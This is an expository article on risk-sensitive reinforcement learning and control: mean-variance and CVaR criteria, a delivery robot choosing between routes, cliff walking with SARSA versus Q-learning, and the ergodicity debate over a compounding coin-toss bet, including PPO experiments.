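# Steady and high-variance trajectories in control and reinforcement learning

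## Trajectories, returns and attitudes to risk

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Control theory is the older engineering discipline of making a physical process, such as a furnace or an aircraft, behave as desired by measuring and correcting it. Designers in both fields often have to choose between a course of action that yields a modest return every time and one that usually yields nothing but occasionally yields a great deal. Which is better depends on what the returns are for, how often the choice recurs and, to a large extent, how well anyone knows the odds.

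Two related faults occur in the same systems. A planner that relies on a learned model may steer toward states that the model describes wrongly. A controller that reacts too strongly to its current estimates can make the process oscillate, sometimes with swings that grow without limit.

### States, policies and returns

Everything outside the agent is its *environment*. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of the environment and picks an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, illustrates this with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state is the charge of the robot's battery, high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also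 go back to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and running the battery flat gives a reward of −3, because somebody has to rescue the robot. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, for instance "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low". A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run.

The *return* is the total reward along one trajectory. In a task with no natural end, this total can grow without limit, so researchers often multiply the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

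One policy can produce different returns, since the robot's battery sometimes lasts through a search and sometimes fails. The *expected return* is the average over all the trajectories the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online tutorial, defines the central problem of the field as finding the policy with the highest expected return. Sutton and Barto go further and propose that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Under that proposal, two policies with the same average are equally good, however much their returns vary.

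Control engineers call the agent of reinforcement learning a controller and its environment a plant. The controller measures the plant, compares the measurement with a target and acts on the difference, called the error. Its action changes the next measurement, which makes this a *feedback loop*. The *gain* is how strongly the controller reacts to a given error. Suppose a room is 2 degrees off its target, and at each step the heating and cooling system moves the temperature towards the target by k times the current error, where k is the gain. At k = 0.5, the error shrinks from 2 to 1 to 0.5. At k = 1.5, each correction overshoots, but the error still shrinks towards zero, running 2, −1, 0.5, −0.25. At k = 2, it alternates between 2 and −2 forever, and at k = 2.5 it grows: 2, −3, 4.5, −6.75.

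### A steady plan and a gamble

Two plans illustrate the main attitudes to risk. A steady plan always returns 1, and a gamble returns 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The gamble's mean return is 10p, so the plans have equal means at p = 0.1. A *risk-neutral* agent ranks plans by their mean alone and has no preference at this value of p. A *risk-averse* agent penalizes spread in returns, so it chooses the steady plan, while a *risk-seeking* agent favors spread and chooses the gamble.

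Now let p be 0.15. The gamble's mean rises to 1.5, so the risk-neutral agent takes it. Most reinforcement learning algorithms would do the same, as Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) observed in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that many applications also need to take the variance into account. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which for the gamble is 100p(1 − p), or 12.75.

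The simplest way to account for risk is to score each plan by its mean minus c times its variance, where c sets the strength of the aversion. The steady plan scores 1 whatever c is. The gamble scores 1.5 − 12.75c, which falls below 1 once c exceeds 0.5/12.75, or about 0.039. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) traces this criterion to Harry Markowitz's work on choosing investments. One odd consequence is that the criterion penalises outcomes above the mean as well as those below it. About 85 per cent of the gamble's variance comes from its wins, since 10 lies much further from the mean of 1.5 than 0 does. Markowitz also proposed *semi-variance*, which counts only outcomes below the mean. The gamble's semi-variance is 1.91, and an agent that uses it rejects the gamble only when c exceeds about 0.26.

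The mean-variance score can even rank a plan above one that never does worse. If the gamble is improved so that it pays 1 when it loses, it always does at least as well as the steady plan. Its mean is then 2.35 and its variance 10.33, but the steady plan still scores higher for any c above about 0.13. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) sets out conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet. The mean-variance score violates one of them, which is that a plan that does at least as well as another in every possible outcome must not count as riskier. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) notes that a penalty on the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, violates the same condition.

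Variance is also awkward to compute with. The standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards and keeps the best continuation from each state. This works for means because a better mean later on improves the overall mean. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, cite an old result of Matthew Sobel's that lower variance later on need not lower the overall variance. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a sure 5 or to a choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of 4 or 6. The sure 1 has no variance, but choosing it gives an overall variance of 4. Choosing the uncertain option gives an overall variance of only 0.5, because 4 and 6 are both close to the 5 on the other branch.

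Even so, engineers in manufacturing and process control tend to prefer the mean-variance score. According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), they want a single parameter they can interpret, and variance corresponds directly to what they already call process variability.

The main alternative is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst fifth. At p = 0.15 the gamble pays nothing 85 per cent of the time, so its worst fifth consists entirely of zeros and its CVaR is 0. The steady plan's CVaR is 1, so the agent rejects the gamble. Raising the prize from 10 to a million would not change this decision, because no win falls within the worst fifth. The gamble's CVaR reaches 1 only at p = 0.82, when losses make up 18 of the worst 20 percentage points and wins make up the other 2, giving an average of 0.02 × 10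 / 0.20 = 1. This calculation counts part of the winning outcome inside the worst fifth and part outside, which is how Sarykalin and colleagues handle discrete payoffs.

CVaR equals the mean when the chosen share includes all outcomes, and it approaches the worst case as the share shrinks. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the worst-case extreme with a self-driving car that never leaves the garage because its only goal is never to crash. In the example of the gamble and the steady payment, even an agent that averages the worst 94 per cent of outcomes refuses a gamble whose mean is 50 per cent higher than the steady payment. CVaR avoids the absurdity of the improved gamble, which it rates equal to the steady plan. Its weakness is that it depends on a part of the distribution where data may be scarce, and Sarykalin and colleagues warn that it can perform poorly on new data when the model of the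 tail is wrong. *R2L* (2025) lists both criteria among those in current use, along with exponential utility, which applies an exponential function to each return before averaging.

### Needing a minimum

An agent that must reach some minimum faces a different problem. Suppose it has one turn and needs at least 5 to survive. It is certain to die if it follows the steady plan and survives with probability 0.15 if it gambles, so it must gamble. It would have to do so even at p = 0.05, where the gamble's mean is only half the steady payment. A risk-neutral agent would make the same choice if its reward were 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, so the behaviour doesn't require a taste for risk, even though it looks risk-seeking. With more turns, the steady plan can become the better choice. Over five turns it brings in exactly 5, which guarantees survival, while five gambles at p = 0.15 include at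 least one win only about 56 per cent of the time.

Biologists call the corresponding prediction about animals the energy budget rule. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes the experiment behind it, in which Thomas Caraco and colleagues offered small birds called yellow-eyed juncos one feeder with a fixed number of seeds and another with a varying number and the same mean. Birds with energy to spare preferred the fixed feeder, and birds running short preferred the varying one. A later correction to the rule predicts that animals with very low or very high energy will be indifferent. The same holds in the example, where an agent that needs 11 on a single turn fails with either plan and one that needs nothing succeeds with either.

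The evidence from other animals is mixed. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports that rats spent less time in patches with variable rewards when the next patch was close. When the journey between patches was long, which makes the environment poorer, the rats no longer avoided variable rewards, but they didn't prefer them either.

### Randomness and ignorance

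So far the agent has known p. Often it doesn't, and it then faces two kinds of uncertainty. Its ignorance about the world, called *epistemic* uncertainty, shrinks with data, but randomness in the world, called *aleatoric* uncertainty, remains however much the agent learns. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) gives the example of a biased coin. Repeated flips let the agent estimate the coin's bias more accurately, but the next flip is still just as random.

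On a single turn, it can make no difference whether the agent knows p. Compare a gamble with a known p of 0.15 with one whose p is either 0.3 or 0, which the agent considers equally likely. Each pays 10 with an overall probability of 0.15, so they score the same on every criterion above. Over 100 turns, the best behaviour differs. When p is known, a risk-neutral agent has nothing to learn and gambles every time, for an expected total of 150. When p is unknown, gambling every time also averages 150, but the agent can do better by trying the gamble ten times and switching permanently to the steady plan if all ten tries lose. If p is 0.3, ten straight losses happen less than 3 per cent of the time and the expected total is about 295. If p is 0, the agent wins nothing in the first ten turns and collects 90 from the steady plan over the rest. The average is about 192, close to the 200 that the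 agent could expect if it learned the true p before the start.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that when the environment is unknown, the best policy has to take into account the information it can expect to gain. Learning can't reduce randomness, so the agent can only decide how much of it to bear. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this distinction using examples of danger. A fixed obstacle threatens a robot only until the robot knows where it is, whereas some actions can still backfire however much the robot learns.

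An agent cannot always learn more about its environment, though. A failed trial may wreck a robot, and in *offline* reinforcement learning, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains, the agent cannot add to its fixed set of recorded data. Its uncertainty about the environment then has to be treated as a risk in itself. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers both this risk and the risk from chance with a single criterion, by applying CVaR to returns that vary for both reasons.

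Two different things that researchers call exploitation also arise from ignorance. *Exploitation* on its own means acting on the current best estimate instead of acting to learn more. An agent that tries a gamble with p = 0.15 ten times will lose every time in about one case out of five. If it then acts on its estimate of zero, it will take the steady plan from then on and never discover that it is giving up 0.5 a turn.

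*Model exploitation* means finding plans that score well only because a learned model or reward is wrong. If a record holds ten trials of each of twenty gambles, all with p = 0.05 and so all worse than the steady plan, the chance that at least one gamble won twice or more is about 83 per cent. In that case, a planner that picks the highest estimate in the record will choose a gamble with an apparent mean of 2 or more and a true mean of 0.5. This error becomes more likely as the planner searches more gambles.

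### The cost of departing from a reference

One brake on model exploitation is to charge a policy for straying from a reference, often the behaviour that produced the data. The usual measure of the distance is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler. For a new distribution P and a reference Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

which is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with P supplying the weights.

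Suppose the reference policy gambles 10 per cent of the time and the new policy gambles half the time. The divergence of the new policy from the reference is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294, or about 0.51. Swapping the two policies changes it to 0.37. A policy that always gambles has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, from this reference. If the reference never gambles, any policy that sometimes does has an infinite divergence from it, so a penalty on the divergence rules out anything the reference never does.

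An agent can then maximise its mean return minus β times the divergence, where β sets the penalty for departing from the reference. At p = 0.15, going from the reference to an even split raises the mean return from 1.05 to 1.25, but it raises the penalised return only if β is below about 0.39.

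## A robot choosing between a short route and a safe one

A loss in the previous section's gamble took one turn from the agent, but some losses also take every later turn. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step, down to a minimum of 0. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd.

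A completed trip is worth 90 points on the short route and 80 on the safe one. The robot completes 99 per cent of its short trips, so the short route averages 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points per trip and looks better by about 9. But if the robot takes the short route every time, it will almost surely be destroyed eventually and earn nothing after that.

### Adding up a working life

To complete its tenth delivery by the short route, the robot has to survive ten crossings of the crowd, which has a probability of 0.99^10. The expected total over N trips is therefore

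90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^N) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^N),

while the safe route brings in 80N.

| Trips | Chance of surviving the short route | Expected total, short route | Total, safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 50 | 61% | 3,519 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |

The safe route's total overtakes the short route's expected total on the 23rd trip. The short route's expected total can never exceed 8,910, however many trips the owner plans, and the safe route's total passes that figure on the 112th trip.

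The table compares the routes over the same number of trips, which is the right comparison if the number of parcels is limited. If time is limited instead, the short route allows twice as many trips. Over 1,000 steps, it earns an expected 5,649 points to the safe route's 4,000, even though the robot would probably not survive that long on the short route. The safe route catches up after about 1,900 steps, when the robot could have made 190 short trips for an expected 7,590 points or 95 safe ones for 7,600.

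The size of the danger matters as much as the horizon. Baumann and colleagues note that the best policy may differ between a small town and a big city. If the chance of destruction in the town is 0.1 per cent per trip, the safe route doesn't overtake the short one until the 240th trip.

These calculations also assume that the robot always takes the same route, but it can do better by switching. Each short trip gains 9.1 points on average and carries a 1 per cent chance of losing all the robot's future earnings. The gain equals the expected loss when those earnings are worth 910 points. With a fixed number of trips, the best plan is to take the safe route until 11 trips remain, then the short one. With a fixed amount of time, the robot should switch when about 800 steps remain.

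The same figure shows how much the choice of route depends on the loss being irreversible. Over a fixed number of trips, the short route would be the better choice every time if the owner could immediately replace a destroyed robot for less than 910 points.

### The case against expected value

Baumann and colleagues use the robot to introduce a general criticism of expected return. They call a reward process *ergodic* if the average reward over time along one run equals the average over many runs at a single time step. They argue that when the two differ, the expected value is a poor objective for an agent that will have only one run. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), which has the same lead author, adds that maximizing expected value favors risky policies whenever the return from success outweighs the failures.

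The robot example is weak evidence for the general thesis of Baumann and colleagues. The standard objective, which they state themselves, is the expected sum of rewards over a whole time horizon, and that sum favours the safe route once the horizon is long enough. The average for a single trip is misleading because it counts destruction as zero points, when a destroyed robot also loses all the deliveries it would have made later. Their comment on the example is narrower than their thesis, since it warns only against relying on short-term averages.

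In this case, choosing the route with the higher expected total is even more cautious than choosing the one with the higher median total. More than half of the robots that take the short route survive 68 trips, so up to that point the median robot collects 90 points a trip and is ahead of a robot on the safe route. The short route's median total falls behind only at the 77th trip, but its mean total falls behind at the 23rd, because early losses lower the mean before there are enough of them to affect the median.

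Over an endless run, the two kinds of average eventually agree. A robot that always takes the short route is eventually destroyed, so its total reward is finite and its average per trip tends to zero. The average across many such robots also tends to zero, because fewer and fewer of them remain. Baumann and colleagues prove that the two averages agree in the long run whenever every run ends up in the same set of states, and here every run ends in destruction. The example does not meet their stricter definition, which requires agreement at every time step, because the mean reward across robots on the tenth trip is still about 81 points. An agent that maximised its expected long-run average would take the safe route, which averages 80 points per trip, over the short route, which averages 0.

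Their criticism is stronger when the stake compounds, as in the repeated bet in the next section, because a longer horizon there doesn't give the cautious choice the higher expected value.

### How discounting brings back the risk

All these totals count a point the same whether it comes on the first trip or the hundredth. Most reinforcement learning agents discount later rewards, and this can reverse the choice. Suppose the robot runs indefinitely, discounts by γ per step and receives each trip's points on arrival. Writing x for γ^10, the discount over ten steps, the two routes are worth

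short: 89.1x / (1 − 0.99x)

safe: 80x² / (1 − x²).

The safe route is worth more only if γ is above about 0.9992. Even at γ = 0.999, the short route is worth about 4,440 points and the safe route about 3,960.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) offers an interpretation that explains why. If an agent has a constant chance of dying at each step, a risk-neutral agent should weight a reward t steps away by γ^t, the probability of surviving to collect it, where γ is the chance of surviving one step. A robot with γ = 0.999 therefore plans as if every step carried a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying it. This assumed risk adds up to about 2 per cent over the 20 steps of the safe route. Over the 10 steps of the short route it adds up to about 1 per cent, and the real risk from the crowd adds another 1 per cent. With the discount, the two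 routes therefore carry about the same risk per trip, and the short one yields more reward.

Whether the short route is a mistake depends on how γ was chosen. If the owner may cancel the service at any step with probability 1 − γ, the discount is accurate and the short route is correct. If the designer chose γ to make learning more stable, the robot is planning for a shorter period than it will operate. Fedus and colleagues warn that the horizon implied by γ may not match the environment, and Baumann and colleagues leave the link between discounting and ergodicity in reinforcement learning as an open question.

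A robot should discount differently if its life expectancy is unknown. Fedus and colleagues reproduce Peter Sozou's result that if the hazard rate is unknown and follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). This falls much more slowly than γ^t at long delays. With this weighting, the total value of the safe route's deliveries grows without limit, while the crowd keeps the short route's total finite. Committing to the safe route is therefore better over an unlimited run for any k. This result depends entirely on the small chance that the hazard is close to zero and the robot will work almost forever.

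### A cliff and an agent that stumbles

The crowd is a danger in the robot's environment, but a learning agent can also endanger itself, because it has to try actions other than the one it currently rates highest. Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates this with a task called cliff walking. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, which documents a software version, describes a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the bottom left corner, the goal in the bottom right and a cliff in the ten cells between them. The agent loses 1 point for each move. If it steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start.

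The shortest path goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, which takes 13 moves. A path one row further back takes 15, and a path along the top row takes 17.

Sutton and Barto's agents choose a random action 10 per cent of the time and otherwise take the action that they currently rate best. This rule is called *ε-greedy*, with ε = 0.1. The random choice is among all four directions, including the one rated best, so the agent takes each of the other three with a probability of ε/4, or 2.5 per cent.

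On the edge path, a single wrong move can cause a fall at 11 points: a step right from the start, or a step down from any of the ten cells above the cliff. The chance of falling on each attempt is 1 − 0.975^11, or about 24 per cent. Since the agent starts again after each fall, it falls about 0.32 times on average before it reaches the goal. Ignoring the time lost to harmless random moves, its average return is about −47, compared with −13 for the path without falls. The two paths further from the cliff have the same risk at the start but almost none after that, and their average returns are about −18 and −20.

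Two standard algorithms respond to this differently. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. After each move, which yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′, both shift the estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

SARSA: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

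SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) is an *on-policy* method, meaning that it estimates the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including random actions. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it estimates the value of always choosing the best action from the next step on, even when the agent behaves differently.

With γ = 1, the best action from the edge cell six moves from the goal is to go right, which is worth −6, so the Q-learning target for a move into that cell is −1 − 6 = −7. The agent sometimes falls from this cell, and its estimate for stepping down drops to about −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for starting over. But the target uses only the highest estimate, so the fall never affects the value of entering the cell. The edge path ends up with its correct value of −13, compared with −15 for the path along the next row, so the agent continues to follow the edge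 and sometimes falls off.

In SARSA, the target for the same move depends on the agent's next action. About once in forty visits the agent steps down, and the target is then −114 instead of −7. This lowers the value of entering the cell by about 2.7 points on average, or about 27 points over the ten edge cells. The agent can avoid nearly all of this loss by making two extra moves. Sutton and Barto found that SARSA learned a path through the upper part of the grid and earned more per attempt during learning than Q-learning did. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports the same difference in a simulation with ε = 0.3.

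SARSA, like Q-learning, ranks paths by their mean return, but it accounts for the random actions the agent takes while exploring. It takes the detour for this reason, not because it is averse to risk. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a three-state example in which the best action changes in the same way. With no random actions, one choice is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. When half of the agent's actions are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8.

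They also proved that if ε stays fixed, SARSA converges to the best policy available to an agent with that amount of noise. If ε instead shrinks towards zero, slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often, they showed that SARSA converges to the same optimal policy as Q-learning. One schedule that works sets ε to a constant below 1 divided by the number of visits to the state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same condition for the two algorithms' values to coincide. Both proofs assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and Q-learning's estimates can diverge when a fitted function replaces the table.

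On the cliff, the edge path's extra risk lowers the expected score by about 266ε points when ε is small, and the detour lowers it by 2. The edge is therefore the better path, even for SARSA, once ε falls below about 0.75 per cent, or roughly one random action in 130.

The choice between the algorithms depends on whether falls during training matter. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* notes that researchers often train Q-learning with random actions and then evaluate it without them. If the training takes place in a simulator, the falls do no real harm, and the trained agent walks the edge safely in 13 moves. Singh and colleagues consider a robot that must explore a dangerous environment throughout its existence. Its estimates should include the harm caused by its own mistakes.

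Phasing out random actions doesn't make the path along the edge safe if the ground is slippery. Gymnasium includes an optional slippery version of the cliff, in which the agent sometimes moves at right angles to the direction it chose. Choosing to go right along the edge can then send the agent over it, so Q-learning's target for that action sometimes includes the reward of −100. If slips are frequent enough for this penalty to outweigh the extra moves of a longer route, Q-learning also learns to keep back from the edge, and continues to do so after exploration ends.

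## A repeated bet whose stake grows and shrinks

The cautious choice in a bet whose stake compounds never catches up in expected value, unlike the delivery robot's safe route. A player starts with 100 and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads adds 50 per cent to the amount staked, and tails removes 40 per cent of it. *The ergodicity problem in economics* (Peters, 2019) used this bet to criticise how economists treat risk, and reinforcement learning researchers have since adopted it as a test.

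A player who stakes everything multiplies their wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 at each toss. These average 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, from 100 to about 13,150 after 100 rounds. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who gets as many heads as tails loses about 5 per cent a round and has 0.52 left after 100 rounds. Finishing ahead takes at least 56 heads in 100 tosses, which has a 14 per cent chance of happening. Over 1,000 tosses it takes 558 heads, and only about one player in 7,000 gets that many.

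*The Peters Paradox* explains that the mean keeps rising because the largest possible gain grows fast enough to outweigh all the more likely losses. After 100 rounds, more than half of the expected wealth comes from the roughly one in 62,000 players who get at least 71 heads.

### The stake that grows fastest

Suppose the player stakes a fraction f of their wealth each round and keeps the rest aside. After n rounds with h heads, their wealth is

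100 × (1 + 0.5f)^h × (1 − 0.4f)^(n−h).

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and dividing the change in the logarithm by n gives the average growth per round. Over a long run the share of heads approaches one half, so the average approaches

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²).

This is the *time-average growth rate*. It peaks where the slope of 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f² is zero, so 0.1 − 0.4f = 0 and f = 0.25. At that stake, wealth grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. At f = 0.5 the growth rate falls to zero, and anyone who regularly stakes more than half will eventually lose nearly everything. Mean wealth grows by 5f per cent a round, so it is highest when the player stakes everything.

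| Fraction staked | Growth of the mean, per round | Long-run growth, per round | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 0.6% | 346 | 186 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0% | 1,181 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 3.75% | −1.9% | 3,970 | 15 |
| 1 | 5% | −5.1% | 13,150 | 0.52 |

In 1956, John Kelly proposed that a gambler should choose the stake with the highest growth rate, a rule now known as the Kelly criterion. When gains and losses are small relative to wealth, following this rule is nearly the same as maximizing the mean-variance score. *Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025) derives the growth rate of a continuously fluctuating stake as its mean percentage gain minus half the variance, which is the mean-variance score with c = ½. For the coin toss, this is roughly 0.05f − 0.101f², which peaks at f = 0.247.

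### Averages across players and along one run

The bet also illustrates ergodicity, the agreement between an average over many runs and an average along one. If the reward is the change in wealth at each toss and every player stakes everything, the mean reward across many players is 5 in the first round and about 626 in the hundredth. One player's average reward over a run is the total change in wealth divided by the number of rounds, and it tends to zero as the player goes broke. The two averages disagree, so the rewards are not ergodic.

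Changes in the logarithm of wealth are ergodic, meaning that the average over many players in one round equals the average over one player's many rounds. Each toss adds 0.405 to the logarithm or subtracts 0.511, so both averages are −0.053. An agent that maximises the expected change in log wealth therefore maximises the long-run growth of its own wealth.

The problem remains even when the agent can see the player's wealth. Baumann and colleagues note that including wealth in the state makes the reward depend only on the current state and the toss, as the standard framework requires. But wealth still never settles into a stable distribution, and staking everything still has the highest expected return.

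*Average-reward* reinforcement learning, which maximises the reward per step over an unlimited run, also leads to staking everything because, as Baumann and colleagues point out, it takes the expected value before letting the run grow long. Reversing the order would not be enough to identify the best stake. At any stake between 0 and 0.5, wealth eventually grows exponentially, and the average reward along a single run grows without limit, so a stake of 1 per cent would score the same as the best one.

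### What PPO learns

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. PPO chose the stake and trained on 100,000 episodes, with the change in wealth as the reward. In 100 runs of 1,000 rounds, the trained policy's median final wealth was 0.00025, about what a constant stake of 69 per cent would leave. PPO had learned a losing policy, though a less extreme one than staking everything.

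The mean was only 115 over those 100 runs and about 48,010 over a million runs, and even the larger figure is probably far too low. With a constant stake of 69 per cent, expected wealth after 1,000 rounds exceeds 10^16, but the runs that account for it are too rare to appear in any simulation. PPO has the same difficulty in training because it can learn only from the jackpots that occur during training.

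### Changing the reward

The researchers then trained PPO with the change in log wealth as its reward. Median final wealth rose to 5,645 and the mean, again over 100 runs, to 15,883. This is a large improvement, although always staking a quarter of current wealth would give a median of about 50,000. Training sometimes got stuck on a policy of staking nothing.

A designer who doesn't know how the rewards arise cannot pick the logarithm in advance, so the researchers developed a way to learn a transformation from a recorded run. They estimate v(u), the average squared change in wealth when wealth is u, by fitting a smooth curve to the record. They then transform wealth x into

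h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u),

with the integral running up to x. This stretches or compresses the scale so that a typical change is equally large at every level of wealth. When the player stakes everything, v(u) is ½(0.5² + 0.4²)u², or 0.205u², and the integral is the logarithm of x divided by about 0.45. In principle, then, the method recovers the logarithm from data. PPO trained with the learned transformation reached a median of 17,517. A fixed exponential transformation, the common choice in risk-averse learning, only taught it to stake nothing.

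They also applied the method to REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy only after an episode ends, in two standard simulations: balancing a pole on a cart and moving the tip of a jointed arm to a target. Between training and testing, they lengthened the pole and one link of the arm. The transformation improved balancing slightly. With the arm, ordinary REINFORCE scored close to the minimum in testing, while the transformed version still succeeded.

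These two tests are weak evidence for the ergodicity explanation. Each comparison used five training runs, and neither task has a stake that compounds. Evening out the rewards may simply make them easier to learn from, a benefit the researchers suggest. The method also needs a whole recorded run before it can compute a transformation, so it can't be used with algorithms that update at every step. The transformation also does not depend on the agent's state.

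### Changing the objective

Sheng and Baumann keep the original reward and have the agent maximise (1 − λ) times the expected return plus λ times the growth rate, where λ is between 0 and 1. Since no agent can observe an endless run, they estimate the growth rate from N successive rewards. They add up the rewards, take the Nth root of the total's absolute value and give the result the same sign as the total.

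Baumann and colleagues report that this method learns a winning policy in the coin toss with λ = 1. Sheng and Baumann also tested it on a simulated spacecraft landing with N = 2, where it beat ordinary multi-step Q-learning for every positive λ they tried, and on a pole-balancing task with N = 5, where it did so for most values.

Their estimate is not strictly a growth rate, however, because the Nth root of a sum of rewards depends on the unit of reward. A growth rate of 1 per cent a round is the same whether wealth is in euros or cents. In the landing task, the method in effect adds a bonus equal to the signed square root of the sum of two successive rewards. This compresses large gains and losses, which may help learning for reasons unrelated to growth. Baumann and colleagues add that the method works only with a finite set of actions and that both λ and N need tuning.

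### Training over repeated rounds

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, changed only the length of the training episodes. In their first test, the agent could multiply its wealth by 1.2 for certain or take a gamble that halved it with probability p and doubled it otherwise. An agent that maximises mean wealth should prefer the gamble until p reaches 0.53, and one that maximises growth only until p reaches 0.37. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network, switched to the safe option near 0.53 after training on single-round episodes. With longer episodes, the switching point moved towards 0.37.

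In the second test, the agent chose how much of its wealth to invest in a gamble that either tripled the investment or cut it to a fifth. At even odds the Kelly fraction is 0.375, while investing everything maximizes mean wealth. Agents trained on single rounds mostly maximized mean wealth, while those trained on episodes of up to 20 rounds invested close to the Kelly fraction across the range of odds.

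This result is odd because the reward in the second test was final wealth minus initial wealth, and its expected value is highest when the agent invests everything, however many rounds the episode lasts. The agents that found the Kelly fraction had therefore failed to maximise their expected reward. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that agents mostly experience typical outcomes, and the arithmetic supports this explanation for long episodes. Over 20 rounds at even odds, about 64 per cent of the expected wealth from full investment comes from runs with at least 19 wins. An agent that invested everything in all 100,000 training episodes would see about two such runs.

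In the first test, the network's training penalty may also have contributed. For large errors, it grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, which pulls estimates away from the mean and towards the median. If these explanations are right, the remedy depends on how the agent learns and how long it trains, and much longer training could bring back the preference for risk. Verbruggen and colleagues also trained single agents to handle all odds, but this took more and longer episodes and was harder to stabilise.

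### Whether growth is the right goal

Peters argues that the prevailing economic theory assumes ergodicity indiscriminately, and that a player who lives through only one sequence of bets should care about growth along that sequence. Economists reply that their theory already deals with the coin toss. In *expected utility theory*, a person can value wealth by any increasing function, called a utility function, and maximises its expected value. *Ergodicity economics*, a primer on the dispute, works out the case of logarithmic utility. Staking all of 100 has an expected utility of 4.55, while keeping the money has a utility of 4.61, so a person with this utility refuses the full bet even if they can play only once. Their best stake is a quarter of their wealth, because they are maximising the same formula as Kelly.

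The economist Paul Samuelson objected that the logarithm is only one utility function among many. He accepted that the Kelly player almost surely ends up ahead in the long run. A player who stakes a quarter is ahead of one who stakes half 69 per cent of the time after 100 rounds and about 96 per cent after 1,000. But someone who values wealth by its square root should stake half in every round, because the rare large wins more than make up for the usual shortfall, and someone who values wealth in proportion to its amount should stake everything. Both answers hold however many rounds remain. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020) also sides with the economists, arguing that they already know betting once differs from making a series of 50 or 100 bets.

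Peters and his collaborators make the distinct claim that the logarithm comes from the way wealth changes, not from anyone's taste. The same person should therefore behave differently when gains add up than when they compound. *Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022) works out the conditions that a growth-maximiser's preferences must satisfy and cites an experiment by Oliver Hulme and colleagues, who reported strong evidence that people adapt their utility functions in this way. That would count against describing behaviour with a fixed utility function, but it doesn't establish what people ought to maximise.

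In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Econ Journal Watch, 2023), Matthew Ford and John Kay argued that Peters's programme is traditional growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification", and that no general theory of decisions can leave out psychology. Hulme, Peters and nine co-authors answered in the same journal that year with *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*. They wrote that Ford and Kay had wrongly taken the theory to apply only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and that in experiments its predictions differ from those of expected utility theory.

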